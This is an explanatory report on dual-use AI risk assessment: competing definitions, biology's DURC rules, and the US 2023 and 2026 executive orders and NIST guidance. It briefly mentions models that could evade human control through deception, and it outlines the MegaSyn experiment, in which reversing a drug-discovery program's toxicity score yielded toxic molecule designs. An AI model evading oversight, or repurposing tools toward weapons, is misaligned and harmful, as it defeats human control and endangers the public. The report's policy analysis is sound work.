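# Dual-use AI risk assessment: why there is no shared vocabulary or standard, and what a common framework would need

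## What dual-use risk assessment is and which terms it relies on

Dual-use AI risk assessment means judging how far an AI model, or a piece of AI research, could help someone cause serious harm as well as do good. AI companies assess a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, before they release it. Government testing institutes and outside researchers assess many of the same models. Assessors consider harms including chemical and biological weapons and attacks on computer systems, and their findings can lead a company to release, restrict or withhold a model.

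Dual-use AI risk assessment took its vocabulary from several older fields. "Dual use" comes from export control and research ethics, "hazard" and "tolerable risk" from product safety, and "threat model" from computer security. Specialists from these fields often work together on AI assessments, and they still use their own field's terms in the original sense.

### Two meanings of "dual use"

The term "dual use" began in export control, according to Hähnel's *Conceptualizing dual use* (2024), a philosopher's study of its competing definitions. Export control distinguishes civil from military uses. The European Union's Dual-Use Regulation, number 2021/821, applies to goods, software and technology that "can be used for both civil and military purposes", including items that could serve in the design, production or delivery of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. According to the official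 summary, EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, exporters need authorisation for anything listed in an annex, which has ten categories of item, from nuclear materials to lasers. Unlisted dual-use items also need authorisation if they are meant for such weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. For surveillance software, the regulation adds a test based on harm rather than military use, which is whether the buyer is likely to use the software for repression or serious violations of human rights.

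American law defines "dual-use" in two ways. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), as described in *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (2013) from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, call an item dual-use if it has both civil applications and military, terrorist or mass-destruction ones. The 2018 export statute, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, adds law enforcement to that list of non-civil applications. A forensic tool for police and private laboratories, with no military use, would therefore fit the statute's definition but not the regulations'. The regulations also cover purely civilian items, so even in export control the term does not define what the government controls.

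In research ethics, a technology is dual-use if it could be used for either beneficial or harmful purposes. American policy on "dual-use research of concern" in the life sciences starts from the same idea.

An item can meet one definition and not the other. For example, a program that copies a person's voice from a short recording, and that anyone can download for free, can give a patient who can no longer speak her own voice back. A scammer can also use it to impersonate someone's son on the phone. An ethicist would call the program dual-use, but an export official would do so only if it also had a military application, since fraud is not a military purpose. *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 policy brief from the Centre for Future Generations, points out that the European rules exclude software "generally available to the public", so the official might have no power over the program even if it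 had a military application.

The two senses also require different kinds of judgement. Hähnel describes a pattern-recognition algorithm that could identify military targets or, after adaptation, cancer cells. An export official can classify it without judging whether the army's cause is just, but an ethicist has to decide whether selecting those targets is a bad use.

A list of controlled items is easy to check, but Hähnel objects that no list is ever complete, that the reasons for including an item are often obscure, and that lists do not rank items by ethical weight. When he wrote, the European list did not yet include AI technologies. A definition based on good and bad purposes is broad enough to avoid gaps in coverage, but it therefore also includes kitchen knives and ordinary computers. Neither approach had produced agreement about AI by 2024, when the Centre for Future Generations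 found no multilateral consensus on whether advanced AI was a dual-use technology.

### The steps of an assessment

The general procedure comes from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, is guidance for the committees that write safety standards for the two main international standards bodies. It tells them to identify a product's likely users, intended use and foreseeable misuse, then list the hazards, estimate the risk from each, and reduce any intolerable risk to a tolerable level. Assessors of frontier models follow much the same steps, but they also test the model's abilities against a threshold before estimating the risk. Competent assessors can disagree at any step in the full sequence, which runs from hazard to threat model, capability evaluation, threshold, risk estimate, safeguard and decision.

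A hazard is a potential source of harm, however likely that harm is. High voltage in a machine is one example. For an AI model, it is less clear what counts as the hazard. One assessor may name only an ability, such as finding weaknesses in software, while another may also include the tools the model can operate and the people who have access to it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a survey by 29 researchers, observes that European guidance covers a model's abilities, its tendencies and the setting in which it runs, while many company frameworks concentrate on abilities and pay less attention to the setting.

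The threat model specifies who could cause which harm, by what route and with what resources. In a simple case from the survey, criminal groups of moderate means use AI to extort money from small companies. The AI model reduces the time and expertise they need, so attacks become more frequent and succeed more often. The same AI model may add very little for a state agency that employs its own experts. Computer-security engineers use "threat model" to mean an account of the dangers to a system, while frontier AI developers sometimes use it to mean the dangers that the system poses to others.

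The next step is the capability evaluation, which tests what the model can do. Its result depends on elicitation, which covers the prompting, tools, extra training and computing power that testers use to bring out the model's full ability. Testers who allow fewer attempts or weaker tools than a determined user would have may underestimate that ability, and small changes in the prompts can also change the score. Even an accurate score doesn't establish how much risk a model poses, because the model may do well on tidy exercises but help much less in a real operation, where goals are vague and circumstances change. Uplift trials, which compare people who have a model with people who do not, measure this help more directly, but they are slow and expensive.

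The assessor then compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or government requires stronger safeguards. Older industries set their limits in terms of harm. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". A capability threshold contains no such figure. It is used as a proxy for risk on the assumption that more ability means more harm, and it doesn't account for how many attackers there are or how well their targets can defend themselves. Developers also disagree about what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. Some would stop work or withhold the model, while others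 would move to a stricter set of safeguards.

An assessor estimates risk by combining likelihood and severity, and there is more than one way to combine them. Suppose one threat has a 10 per cent chance of causing a loss of 1 million euros, and another has a 0.001 per cent chance of causing a loss of 10 billion. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives an expected loss of 100,000 euros for both, so an assessor who multiplies ranks them as equal. One who treats every possible catastrophe as a top priority ranks the second higher. The estimate can also take different forms. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows a verbal score such as "moderate", a matrix, or a range of percentages and sums of money.

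Many developers estimate only marginal risk, the difference that a new model makes against some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found baselines as different as human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. The choice of baseline can decide whether a model passes. For example, a rule might forbid any model from adding more than 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a serious attack. Five successive models that each add 1.5 points would all pass if the company compared each with its predecessor, even though together they add 7.5 points. If it compared each with the world before the first model, the second would fail. The survey describes this gradual buildup of risk as a "boiling frog" dynamic.

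A safeguard is any measure that reduces misuse, such as training a model to refuse requests, filtering its output or limiting who may use it. One assessor may report a model's inherent risk, before safeguards, while another reports its residual risk, which remains after them. If the assessors don't say which they are reporting, two accurate figures for the same model can seem to contradict each other. Residual risk is harder to estimate because many AI safeguards are too new to have a long record of use. Guide 51 ranks safeguards by how reliable they are, with design changes first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users, which people may ignore.

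The last step is the decision, which may cover only public release or also the model's use inside the company that built it, which outsiders seldom see. Assessors may weigh benefits against harms or refuse to. They must also decide whether one unacceptable risk rules out an otherwise acceptable model, and Ziosi and colleagues report that company frameworks often leave this unstated.

### Why "risk" is itself in dispute

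Standards bodies use two definitions of risk. ISO's general standard, *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018), defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", with a note that the effect may be positive, negative or both. Guide 51 defines it as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm", where harm means injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment.

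When a company considers releasing a model, the chance that sales beat the forecast is a risk under ISO 31000, and so is the chance that a rival launches first. An injury to a stranger counts only if it affects one of the company's objectives. Under Guide 51, the injury counts whatever the company's objectives are, and sales do not count. Guide 51's safety definition suits dual-use assessment better because the likely victims are people outside the organisation who had no part in setting its objectives. Ziosi and colleagues similarly take most of their content from Guide 51, though they take the order of steps from ISO 31000.

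ISO 31000 was not meant to replace the safety definition. The summary accompanying BSI's *Risk management vocabulary guidelines for use in standards* (2002) refers readers to Guide 51 for safety matters. The vocabulary's successor, from ISO (2022), warns that specialists may need to replace its terms with those of their own discipline. Translation adds to the confusion. The *risk* entry (2013) in Electropedia, the electrotechnical commission's online dictionary, notes that the French *risque* can also mean what English speakers call a hazard, and ISO 31000 notes that some languages have no direct equivalent of "likelihood".

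The dispute has reached legislation in AI. The EU's AI Act concerns risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre objected in 2024 that international standards tend instead to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI. The European standards bodies have therefore drafted their own standard, prEN 18228. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)* describes the draft as covering the same three kinds of risk as the Act. That makes it broader than Guide 51, whose definition of harm does not mention rights. The standard was still a draft in autumn 2026, when the German standards institute held a public enquiry on it that closed on 11 November.

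The existing AI standards are also dated. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the main ones, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, both from 2023, mostly address narrow systems, which are built for a particular task. If a program is built to read X-rays, that intended use limits the hazards an assessor has to look for. A general-purpose model has no such limit, and other firms may retrain it for purposes its developer never considered.

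### Words, measurements and decision rules

Two assessments of a model may differ because the assessors lack shared terms, shared measurements or shared rules for acting on results. Assessors can agree on one of these without agreeing on the others, though people often describe all three as a single missing "standard".

Suppose two institutes agree to call a model dangerous if it gives a novice substantial help with a cyberattack, but they test it under different conditions. One records a success rate of 60 per cent after giving the model ten attempts at each task and a full set of tools, while the other records 25 per cent with a single attempt and no tools. Even if they adopt the same test conditions and both record 60 per cent, one government might allow release with monitoring while another forbids it, because they disagree about how much danger the public should accept in return for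 the model's benefits.

Assessors can also share a rule without sharing a measurement. European transport regulators require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Two AI developers could both adopt that principle and still reach opposite results if one compared its new model with its own last model and the other compared its new model with a world without such models.

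The three kinds of agreement come about in different ways. A committee can settle what a word means by vote. Agreement on a measurement requires experiments that other laboratories can repeat, and Ziosi and colleagues list the validity of capability tests among the problems that lack scientific consensus. Agreement on decision rules depends on values, which test results cannot supply and which may differ between societies. Guide 51 accordingly defines tolerable risk as the level people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society".

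The European draft sets out terminology and a process, and it requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk. But it does not specify what level of risk is acceptable, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), the notice of the draft from the German institute DIN. Two companies could fully comply with the draft, find the same residual risk in the same kind of system, and make opposite decisions about release.

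## Biology's definition of dual-use research, applied to AI research

Almost any biological research could help someone do harm, so a definition of dual use that includes all of it doesn't help reviewers decide which research needs scrutiny. Over two decades, American scientists and officials narrowed the ethicists' definition until a reviewer could apply it to a single grant proposal. Several scholars have since proposed similar rules for AI research, but such rules suit AI much less well than biology.

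### Seven experiments and a list of agents

In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control pest mice unexpectedly produced a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated animals. Three years later, a committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report. It named seven "experiments of concern", which would make a vaccine ineffective, make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, make it more virulent, help it spread, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or help turn an agent or toxin into a weapon. The committee defined each experiment by its result, so a reviewer did not have to guess the scientist's motives or every later use.

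The US government turned this idea into policy in 2012, under the name "dual-use research of concern", or DURC. The policy added a list of 15 dangerous agents and toxins to the seven kinds of experiment, and a project needed oversight only if it involved both a listed agent or toxin and a listed kind of experiment. ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, an overview from the health department's preparedness office, explains that the 2012 policy covered research the government funded or conducted, while a 2014 policy covered the institutions that received its funding. Guidance in 2017 added a separate review for work that might create a pathogen able to cause a pandemic.

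The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged and widened these rules. It uses "dual use research" in the ethicists' broad sense and reserves "dual use research of concern" (DURC) for projects whose results someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat to health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

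The policy's main category has a three-part test. The work must involve a listed agent or toxin, experts must reasonably anticipate at least one of nine listed outcomes, and reviewers must then judge that the project meets the definition of DURC. "Reasonably anticipated" means that experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. A stricter category, which requires department-level review, covers pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

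Suppose a laboratory wants to measure how long a listed virus survives on hospital door handles. The project is not DURC, because it would measure the virus's survival without increasing it. If the laboratory instead planned to alter the virus so that it survived longer, the proposal would match both lists, and reviewers would have to consider what someone could do with the result. Checking the lists is quick, and experts then need to judge only the projects that match both.

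### The 2025 order and the policy that followed

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order suspending federally funded research that could be "dangerous gain-of-function" work, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. The order also directed agencies to revise or replace the policy. The order's list of covered activities resembled the old DURC outcomes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, but the order left unclear whether officials would still treat DURC and gain-of-function research separately.

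The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, replaced the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It does not define "dual use research" or DURC. It bans federal funding for an experiment on a biological agent if the experiment is meant to produce, does produce or carries a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, and if the work could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Most of the outcomes resemble those in the Fink report. Work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes may go ahead only after an independent body has reviewed it.

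The 2024 policy allowed reviewers to approve a dangerous experiment if its benefits justified the risks and the laboratory had a plan to reduce those risks. The 2026 policy requires the plan to show how the laboratory will avoid the experiment altogether.

The government removed the list of agents but kept a list of outcomes, which it describes as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. Projects with unlisted microbes therefore no longer escape review, but reviewers have lost the quickest way to clear harmless projects. Even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that the vague wording will complicate matters, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news summary *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

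The new system was not yet fully working in late 2026. *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, gave agencies 120 days to publish guidance and kept flagged projects paused until NIH set its own requirements. The 120 days ended in mid-November. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, still placed the policy under future changes and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance.

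### A drug-discovery program that designed toxic molecules

These policies were all written for laboratories that handle microbes and toxins. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company, handled neither in the experiment that scholars of dual-use AI cite most often.

The company uses AI to look for new drugs. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, runs a conference on converging technologies, and the company prepared a talk for it on how someone could misuse drug-discovery AI. The talk began as a thought experiment and became "a computational proof", a phrase that Ekins, the company's chief executive, reproduces in his slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*.

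The company's program, MegaSyn, generates molecules and scores them with models that predict their effects. Normally a molecule gains points if the models predict it will work as a drug and loses points if they predict it will be toxic. For the talk, the researchers reversed the toxicity score so that the program favoured poisonous molecules. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reports that the program proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold in under six hours. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new molecules that the models rated as more toxic than the known ones.

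The researchers were struck by how closely this resembled their normal work. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, they had already used MegaSyn to look for drugs that act on the same target in the body as a known nerve agent, because such drugs can help people with Alzheimer's disease.

The experiment showed that a small change of goal can make a working drug-discovery program design toxic molecules. The researchers did not make or test any of the molecules, so the 40,000 designs are only predicted to be toxic, and some of those predictions are probably wrong. They also did not compare people who had the program with people who lacked it, so the result does not show how much it would help an attacker.

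von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, a computational scientist's response, called AI-designed chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already has enough such agents. His objection is persuasive if making a weapon is much harder than designing one, because extra designs would then remove no real obstacle. Lentzos, one of the paper's co-authors, had a more modest use for the result, which she hoped would be a starting point for policy. Hendrix, in *Researchers warn AI for drug discovery could make biochemical weapons*, lists what she and her colleagues recommended, including more ethical training for science and computing students and an industry code of conduct under which companies would train staff and secure their technology.

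No existing category of review covered the project. Urbina and colleagues acknowledge federal funding from two NIH grants, but the DURC policies of the time applied to experiments with 15 listed agents and toxins, and this project used none of them. The researchers worked only with data and a computer, and the program produced descriptions of synthetic chemicals. The project also had no human subjects, so an ethics board for human-subjects research would have had no reason to see it.

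### Proposals for AI research

Some ethicists propose rewriting biology's seven DURC categories for large language models and classing research on powerful ones as DURC. "Escaping diagnostic detection", for instance, might become "escaping tools that detect machine-written propaganda". The label would bring scrutiny rather than a ban, and would divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users. Supporters accept that strict rules could discourage researchers from publishing models openly and shut out less established teams.

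One objection is that propaganda is much less harmful than a pandemic, so the comparison with biology exaggerates the danger of a text generator. Defenders of the comparison reply that the amount of harm matters more than how it is caused, and that convincing falsehoods spread in large numbers could damage a whole democracy. They also borrow a practical lesson from biology. Harm occurs only after someone makes a discovery, a malicious person obtains it, and that person uses it successfully. Funders, publishers, companies and governments can each intervene at a different step, so no single safeguard has to be perfect.

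Biologists and AI companies already apply this lesson to synthetic DNA. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter in June 2026 asking lawmakers to make sellers screen online orders for synthetic DNA. Screening could stop a dangerous order even if an AI model had helped design the DNA.

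In *Thorny Roses* (2023), Kaffee, Arora and colleagues surveyed people who work on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, on their views of misuse. The survey ran from April to June 2022, and 48 of its 256 participants completed it. Of these 48, 77 per cent called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46 per cent thought about it often or always. The largest group, 31.8 per cent, took no steps to prevent misuse of their work, while 22.7 per cent tried to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse. Only 37.5 per cent felt positive about their institutions' support.

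These percentages are rough because they come from 48 respondents, nearly all in Europe or North America. People who complete 23 questions about misuse probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so researchers as a whole may pay it even less attention.

Kaffee and colleagues used the answers to write a definition. They had first shown respondents a single sentence about tasks that someone could intentionally use for a harmful secondary purpose. A slight majority agreed with it, but most found it too vague. The final version defines dual use as the "malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts that were developed without harmful intent". It excludes unintended harms, such as gender bias in a translation program, and tools whose main purpose is harmful. Kaffee and colleagues put programs that predict whether offenders will commit new crimes in the second group.

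Requiring malice makes the definition precise but hard to apply consistently. Kaffee and colleagues' own opening example of misuse is a mental health company that used ChatGPT to answer people who had come for help. That may have been careless, but it was hardly malicious, and other ethicists count harm from serious negligence as dual use for this reason. In the 2026 essay *When Intent Isn't Enough*, the bioethicist Williams-Jones argues more generally that intent captures only a small part of responsibility, because other people adapt and recombine research in ways its authors cannot foresee.

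The survey also led to a checklist, short enough for conferences to add to their existing ethics forms. It draws on questions respondents said they asked themselves, such as whether to build a tool at all and how a government might use it for surveillance. Respondents mostly discussed misuse while choosing a topic or writing up, and thought about it less after submitting a paper. Kaffee and colleagues therefore aimed the checklist at the later stages of a project, when the code, data or model exists and its possible harms are often easier to see. However, authors fill in the checklist themselves, so two authors could answer differently about the same tool.

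Hähnel proposes classifying risks by their type, who might misuse the work, and who would suffer from it. For the type of risk, he distinguishes things that people can use directly to cause harm, such as gene-editing tools, from things that contribute to harm indirectly, such as language models. MegaSyn's risk is partly indirect because someone would still have to make the molecules. The likely abuser is a person with chemical expertise, and the victims could be anyone.

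A general language model would need many such entries, such as a fraudster who deceives pensioners or a government that tracks dissidents. Hähnel expects this because he thinks an item's potential for misuse depends on its social setting as well as its built-in properties. His scheme would make assessments easier to compare, because assessors would have to state whose misuse they had considered. But it would not give reviewers the quick yes or no that biologists get from a list.

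Other proposals address who should assess risks and when. Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, argues that precautions must begin early in the research process because AI is so difficult to govern. He recommends risk assessments at the outset, checklists, and pre-registration, in which researchers record their plans before starting. He also wants research ethics committees to judge how others might misuse a project, using procedures designed for AI but inspired by medical research.

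Medical committees would need a wider remit to do this. They exist mainly to protect study participants, and Kaffee and colleagues complain that ethical review still concentrates on individual subjects and neglects effects on society. Under American regulations, boards that review human-subject research should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. An AI project with no human subjects may have no other effects worth reviewing.

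### Why a general-purpose model does not fit

The 2024 three-part test is difficult to apply to a new general-purpose language model. A reviewer has no list of agents to consult, because the model has no single dangerous ingredient. The reviewer could write a list of outcomes, such as "helps a novice break into computer systems", but training improves many abilities at once, and the developer often cannot tell beforehand which of them the model will acquire.

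The definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC) covers results that someone could misapply with little or no modification. A user can redirect a general-purpose model by typing a different request, so almost every such model would qualify. A committee therefore could not use the definition to decide which advanced language models to examine first.

Risks also often become apparent later in AI research than in biology. A virologist's proposal names the microbe and the planned change, so reviewers know most of what they need before the work begins. Many uses of a language model appear only after its release, when other companies connect it to new tools or retrain it. Biology experiments can also have unexpected results, as the mousepox study showed, and both the 2024 and 2026 policies require researchers to stop work if an experiment becomes dangerous. An AI company can similarly withdraw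 a model that runs on its own computers. But it cannot recall a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that make the model work, because anyone may have a copy.

The American biology rules also rely on public money for enforcement. A laboratory that breaks the 2026 policy can lose its federal grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. That is a serious threat to a university, but not to an AI company that funds its research from investment and sales. The policy also asks institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight, and warns that failing to do so may affect their chances of getting federal funding and contracts later.

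A legal ban on certain lines of AI research would cover private companies. But Kaffee and colleagues cite the legal scholars Marchant and Pope, who argued in 2009 that governments can seldom enforce such bans across borders, that laws quickly go out of date in a fast-moving field, and that nobody can reliably predict which discoveries will prove harmful.

### Where early review can still work

These objections apply mainly to general-purpose models. Some AI projects are narrow enough that a reviewer can foresee the danger from the proposal alone. The plan for the MegaSyn experiment, for example, contained one change with one predictable result, so a committee could have recognised the hazard without any list of agents. It could then have asked whether the experiment was necessary, who would have access to the output and how much detail the researchers should publish.

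Biological design tools are a larger group of such projects. They are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design things such as protein structures. Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, argue that the tools' accuracy and ability to produce new designs create significant dual-use risks. Because each tool has a stated purpose and known training data, a reviewer can ask, much as in biology, whether experts would expect the work to produce one of a few dangerous results.

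Early review of these projects would still miss a general-purpose model that acquired the same abilities without anyone planning it. It could also burden harmless research if committees defined the group too broadly, since most people who design proteins are looking for medicines or studying how cells work. Early review is most useful where the possible harm is severe and there are few enough projects for experts to read each proposal.

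The U.S. Government's 2024 policy included a category of this kind. It encouraged but did not require institutions to review computational research, whoever funded it, if the work could produce models "directly enabling the design of" an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a new biological agent or toxin. Reviewers were to decide whether the research should go ahead and, if so, how to share its results responsibly. The wording would probably not have covered MegaSyn, because its molecules were synthetic chemicals. A federal notice, *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models*, referred readers to the same policy for the meaning of dual-use biological research.

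The 2026 policy replaced that guidance. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless the research involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. A federally funded team may therefore use an AI model to design a new virus, and the policy's restrictions on dangerous research begin to apply when the team proposes to make it. The White House science office is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology.

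## The United States: from "dual-use foundation model" to "covered frontier model"

American officials have twice tried to define dangerous general-purpose AI models, because a list of pathogens could not identify them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 publicly defined a "dual-use foundation model". President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed another, under which the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to designate "covered frontier models".

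### The public definition of 2023

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that its developer or other companies can adapt to many tasks. Executive Order 14110 classed such a model as dual-use if it met tests of breadth, size and ability. The full definition appears in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and voluntary standards.

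To meet the breadth test, a model had to be trained on broad data and be usable in many contexts. It also generally had to learn by self-supervision, which means predicting hidden parts of its data without human-written labels. The size test required "at least tens of billions of parameters", the adjustable numbers inside a model. Finally, the model had to perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, including economic security, or to public health or safety. It did not need a military application, because the order used "dual-use" in the research-ethics sense.

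The order gave three examples of the third test. A model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in a wide range of targets. Or it might evade human control through deception or obfuscation.

Each example needs different evidence. An assessor needs an uplift trial to show that a model lowers a barrier for non-experts, but can measure its hacking ability by testing the model alone. Evasion of human control depends on how the model tends to behave and could happen without a malicious user. The order also attached no numbers to words like "substantially", "powerful" and "high levels", so two assessors with identical test results could classify the same model differently.

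A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to reach the required level. Safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, did not exempt it, so the definition concerned inherent risk.

In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a set of comments on NIST's first draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues estimated that developers had publicly released at least 180 models that met the definition's tests of size and self-supervision. About 120 remained after they removed narrow models, such as those trained only on biological sequences. They thought that few of the remaining models, if any, posed serious risks. The definition therefore relied mostly on its vaguest part, the test of ability, to separate the risky models from the rest.

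The order based its reporting rules on computing power instead. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, a company had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 (100 trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Companies had to tell the department about their training plans, their security measures and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful.

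The definition and the reporting thresholds covered different models. Engineers often estimate the operations needed to train a language model as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. By that estimate, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. It would easily meet the definition's size requirement but use only about a sixteenth of the computing power that triggered a report. A protein model with 5 billion parameters would be too small and too narrow for the definition, yet its developer would have to report it if training took more than 10^23 operations.

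A computing limit is practical because a company can calculate before training begins how much computing power a model will need. The European Union and California also use such limits. But computing power is a poor guide to danger. The U.S. AI Safety Institute cautioned that computing power, training data and parameter count have an "uncertain relationship" to what a model can do and how someone might misuse it.

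### NIST's guidance and the objections to it

Biden's order told the Commerce Department to produce guidelines for testing dual-use foundation models. The AI Safety Institute published two drafts of the guidelines, both numbered NIST AI 800-1, in 2024 and January 2025. They were voluntary and dealt only with deliberate misuse, so they did not address a model that evaded human control without a malicious user, even though such a model could meet the order's definition. They did cover some harms not among the order's three examples, such as sexual images of children and intimate images of real people made without their consent.

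The second draft has seven objectives for developers: to identify misuse risk, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure misuse risk, reduce it, monitor misuse after release, and disclose what they have done.

The work starts before training, when a developer studies similar existing models to forecast the planned model's abilities. The developer then writes threat models, which the institute calls "threat profiles", listing the tasks an attacker must complete and those the model could help with. For each profile, the developer estimates the marginal risk, which is the risk the model would add beyond that posed by tools attackers already have.

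Once a model exists, the institute recommends starting with cheap automated tests, which may be enough to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability. If the results are unclear or worrying, the developer should run slower, more precise tests. Testers should elicit the best performance they can and allow for attackers who have more resources than they do. A red team should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would.

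The institute also asked developers to describe each evaluation "in enough detail to reproduce it", the recommendation that would have done the most to make results comparable between laboratories. But developers could replace any recommended practice with their own and still claim to meet the objective, so two companies could follow the guidance and produce results that nobody could compare.

Schuett and colleagues work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an Oxford research organisation, but commented in their own names. They objected that developers could not tell which models the first draft covered. They wanted NIST to name some clear cases, such as including any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and excluding models that handle only images, but to leave some ambiguity because nobody yet knew exactly which models were dangerous. They also wanted the guidance to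 mention biological design tools, which often do not fit the order's definition. In the second draft, the institute kept the definition and noted only that many smaller, specialised models can also do harm.

Their other main objection was to how NIST wanted companies to decide whether to release a model. Under the first draft, a developer would set the level of misuse risk it considered unacceptable, estimate the model's risk, and release the model only if the estimate was below that level. Schuett and colleagues replied that such estimates were too unreliable to settle the decision. For example, if a company will accept a yearly chance of one in 10,000 that its model contributes to a serious attack, and its experts' estimates range from one in 1,000 to one in a million, the model passes or fails depending on which expert the company believes.

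Schuett and colleagues proposed that developers rely on capability thresholds instead of limits on risk. A company could release a model if it lacked the dangerous capability or had adequate safeguards. Risk estimates would help the company set those thresholds and would remain one consideration among several. Schuett and colleagues admitted that limits on risk are better in principle but argued that developers can measure capabilities more reliably.

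They acknowledged that ability is not easy to measure either. A model might score well on a public test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction because it has memorised the answers. Under their proposal, the company still has to judge how much risk is acceptable when it chooses the threshold, but it does so in advance, when it is under less pressure to release a finished model.

Schuett and colleagues also found the first draft's vocabulary inconsistent. NIST used "risk threshold" and "risk tolerance" interchangeably, and in one place used "risk threshold" for the chance that someone would steal the model. It mostly wrote "capabilities of concern" where a British government paper on the same subject wrote "dangerous capabilities". They defined five terms, with separate definitions for thresholds of risk, capability and computing power.

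The second draft is closer to their view on release decisions. It asks developers to choose safeguards suited to each expected ability and to base release on how well those safeguards work. It mentions an organisation's risk tolerance only as something to consider. Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the month the second draft appeared, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That left the guidance based on a definition from an order no longer in force.

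### The classified threshold of 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model has reached the threshold that makes it a "covered frontier model". NIST, which wrote the guidance under Biden's order, is only one of the bodies the three agencies must consult.

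The order does not say what counts as an advanced cyber capability or where the threshold lies. It also sets no minimum size, breadth or computing power. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would have met the 2023 definition, yet it would not be a covered frontier model. A small model trained only on computer code would have failed the 2023 tests of size and breadth, but the NSA could designate it in 2026 if it were good enough at hacking.

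Participation is voluntary. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order rules out using these provisions to require a licence or approval for new models.

The order treats these models as both dangerous and useful for defence. It tells CISA to help operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get cybersecurity tools and, where appropriate, covered frontier models themselves. The Congressional Research Service compares the designation to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of items such as sensors and lasers. In that comparison, "dual-use" has its export-control meaning of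 having both civilian and military uses.

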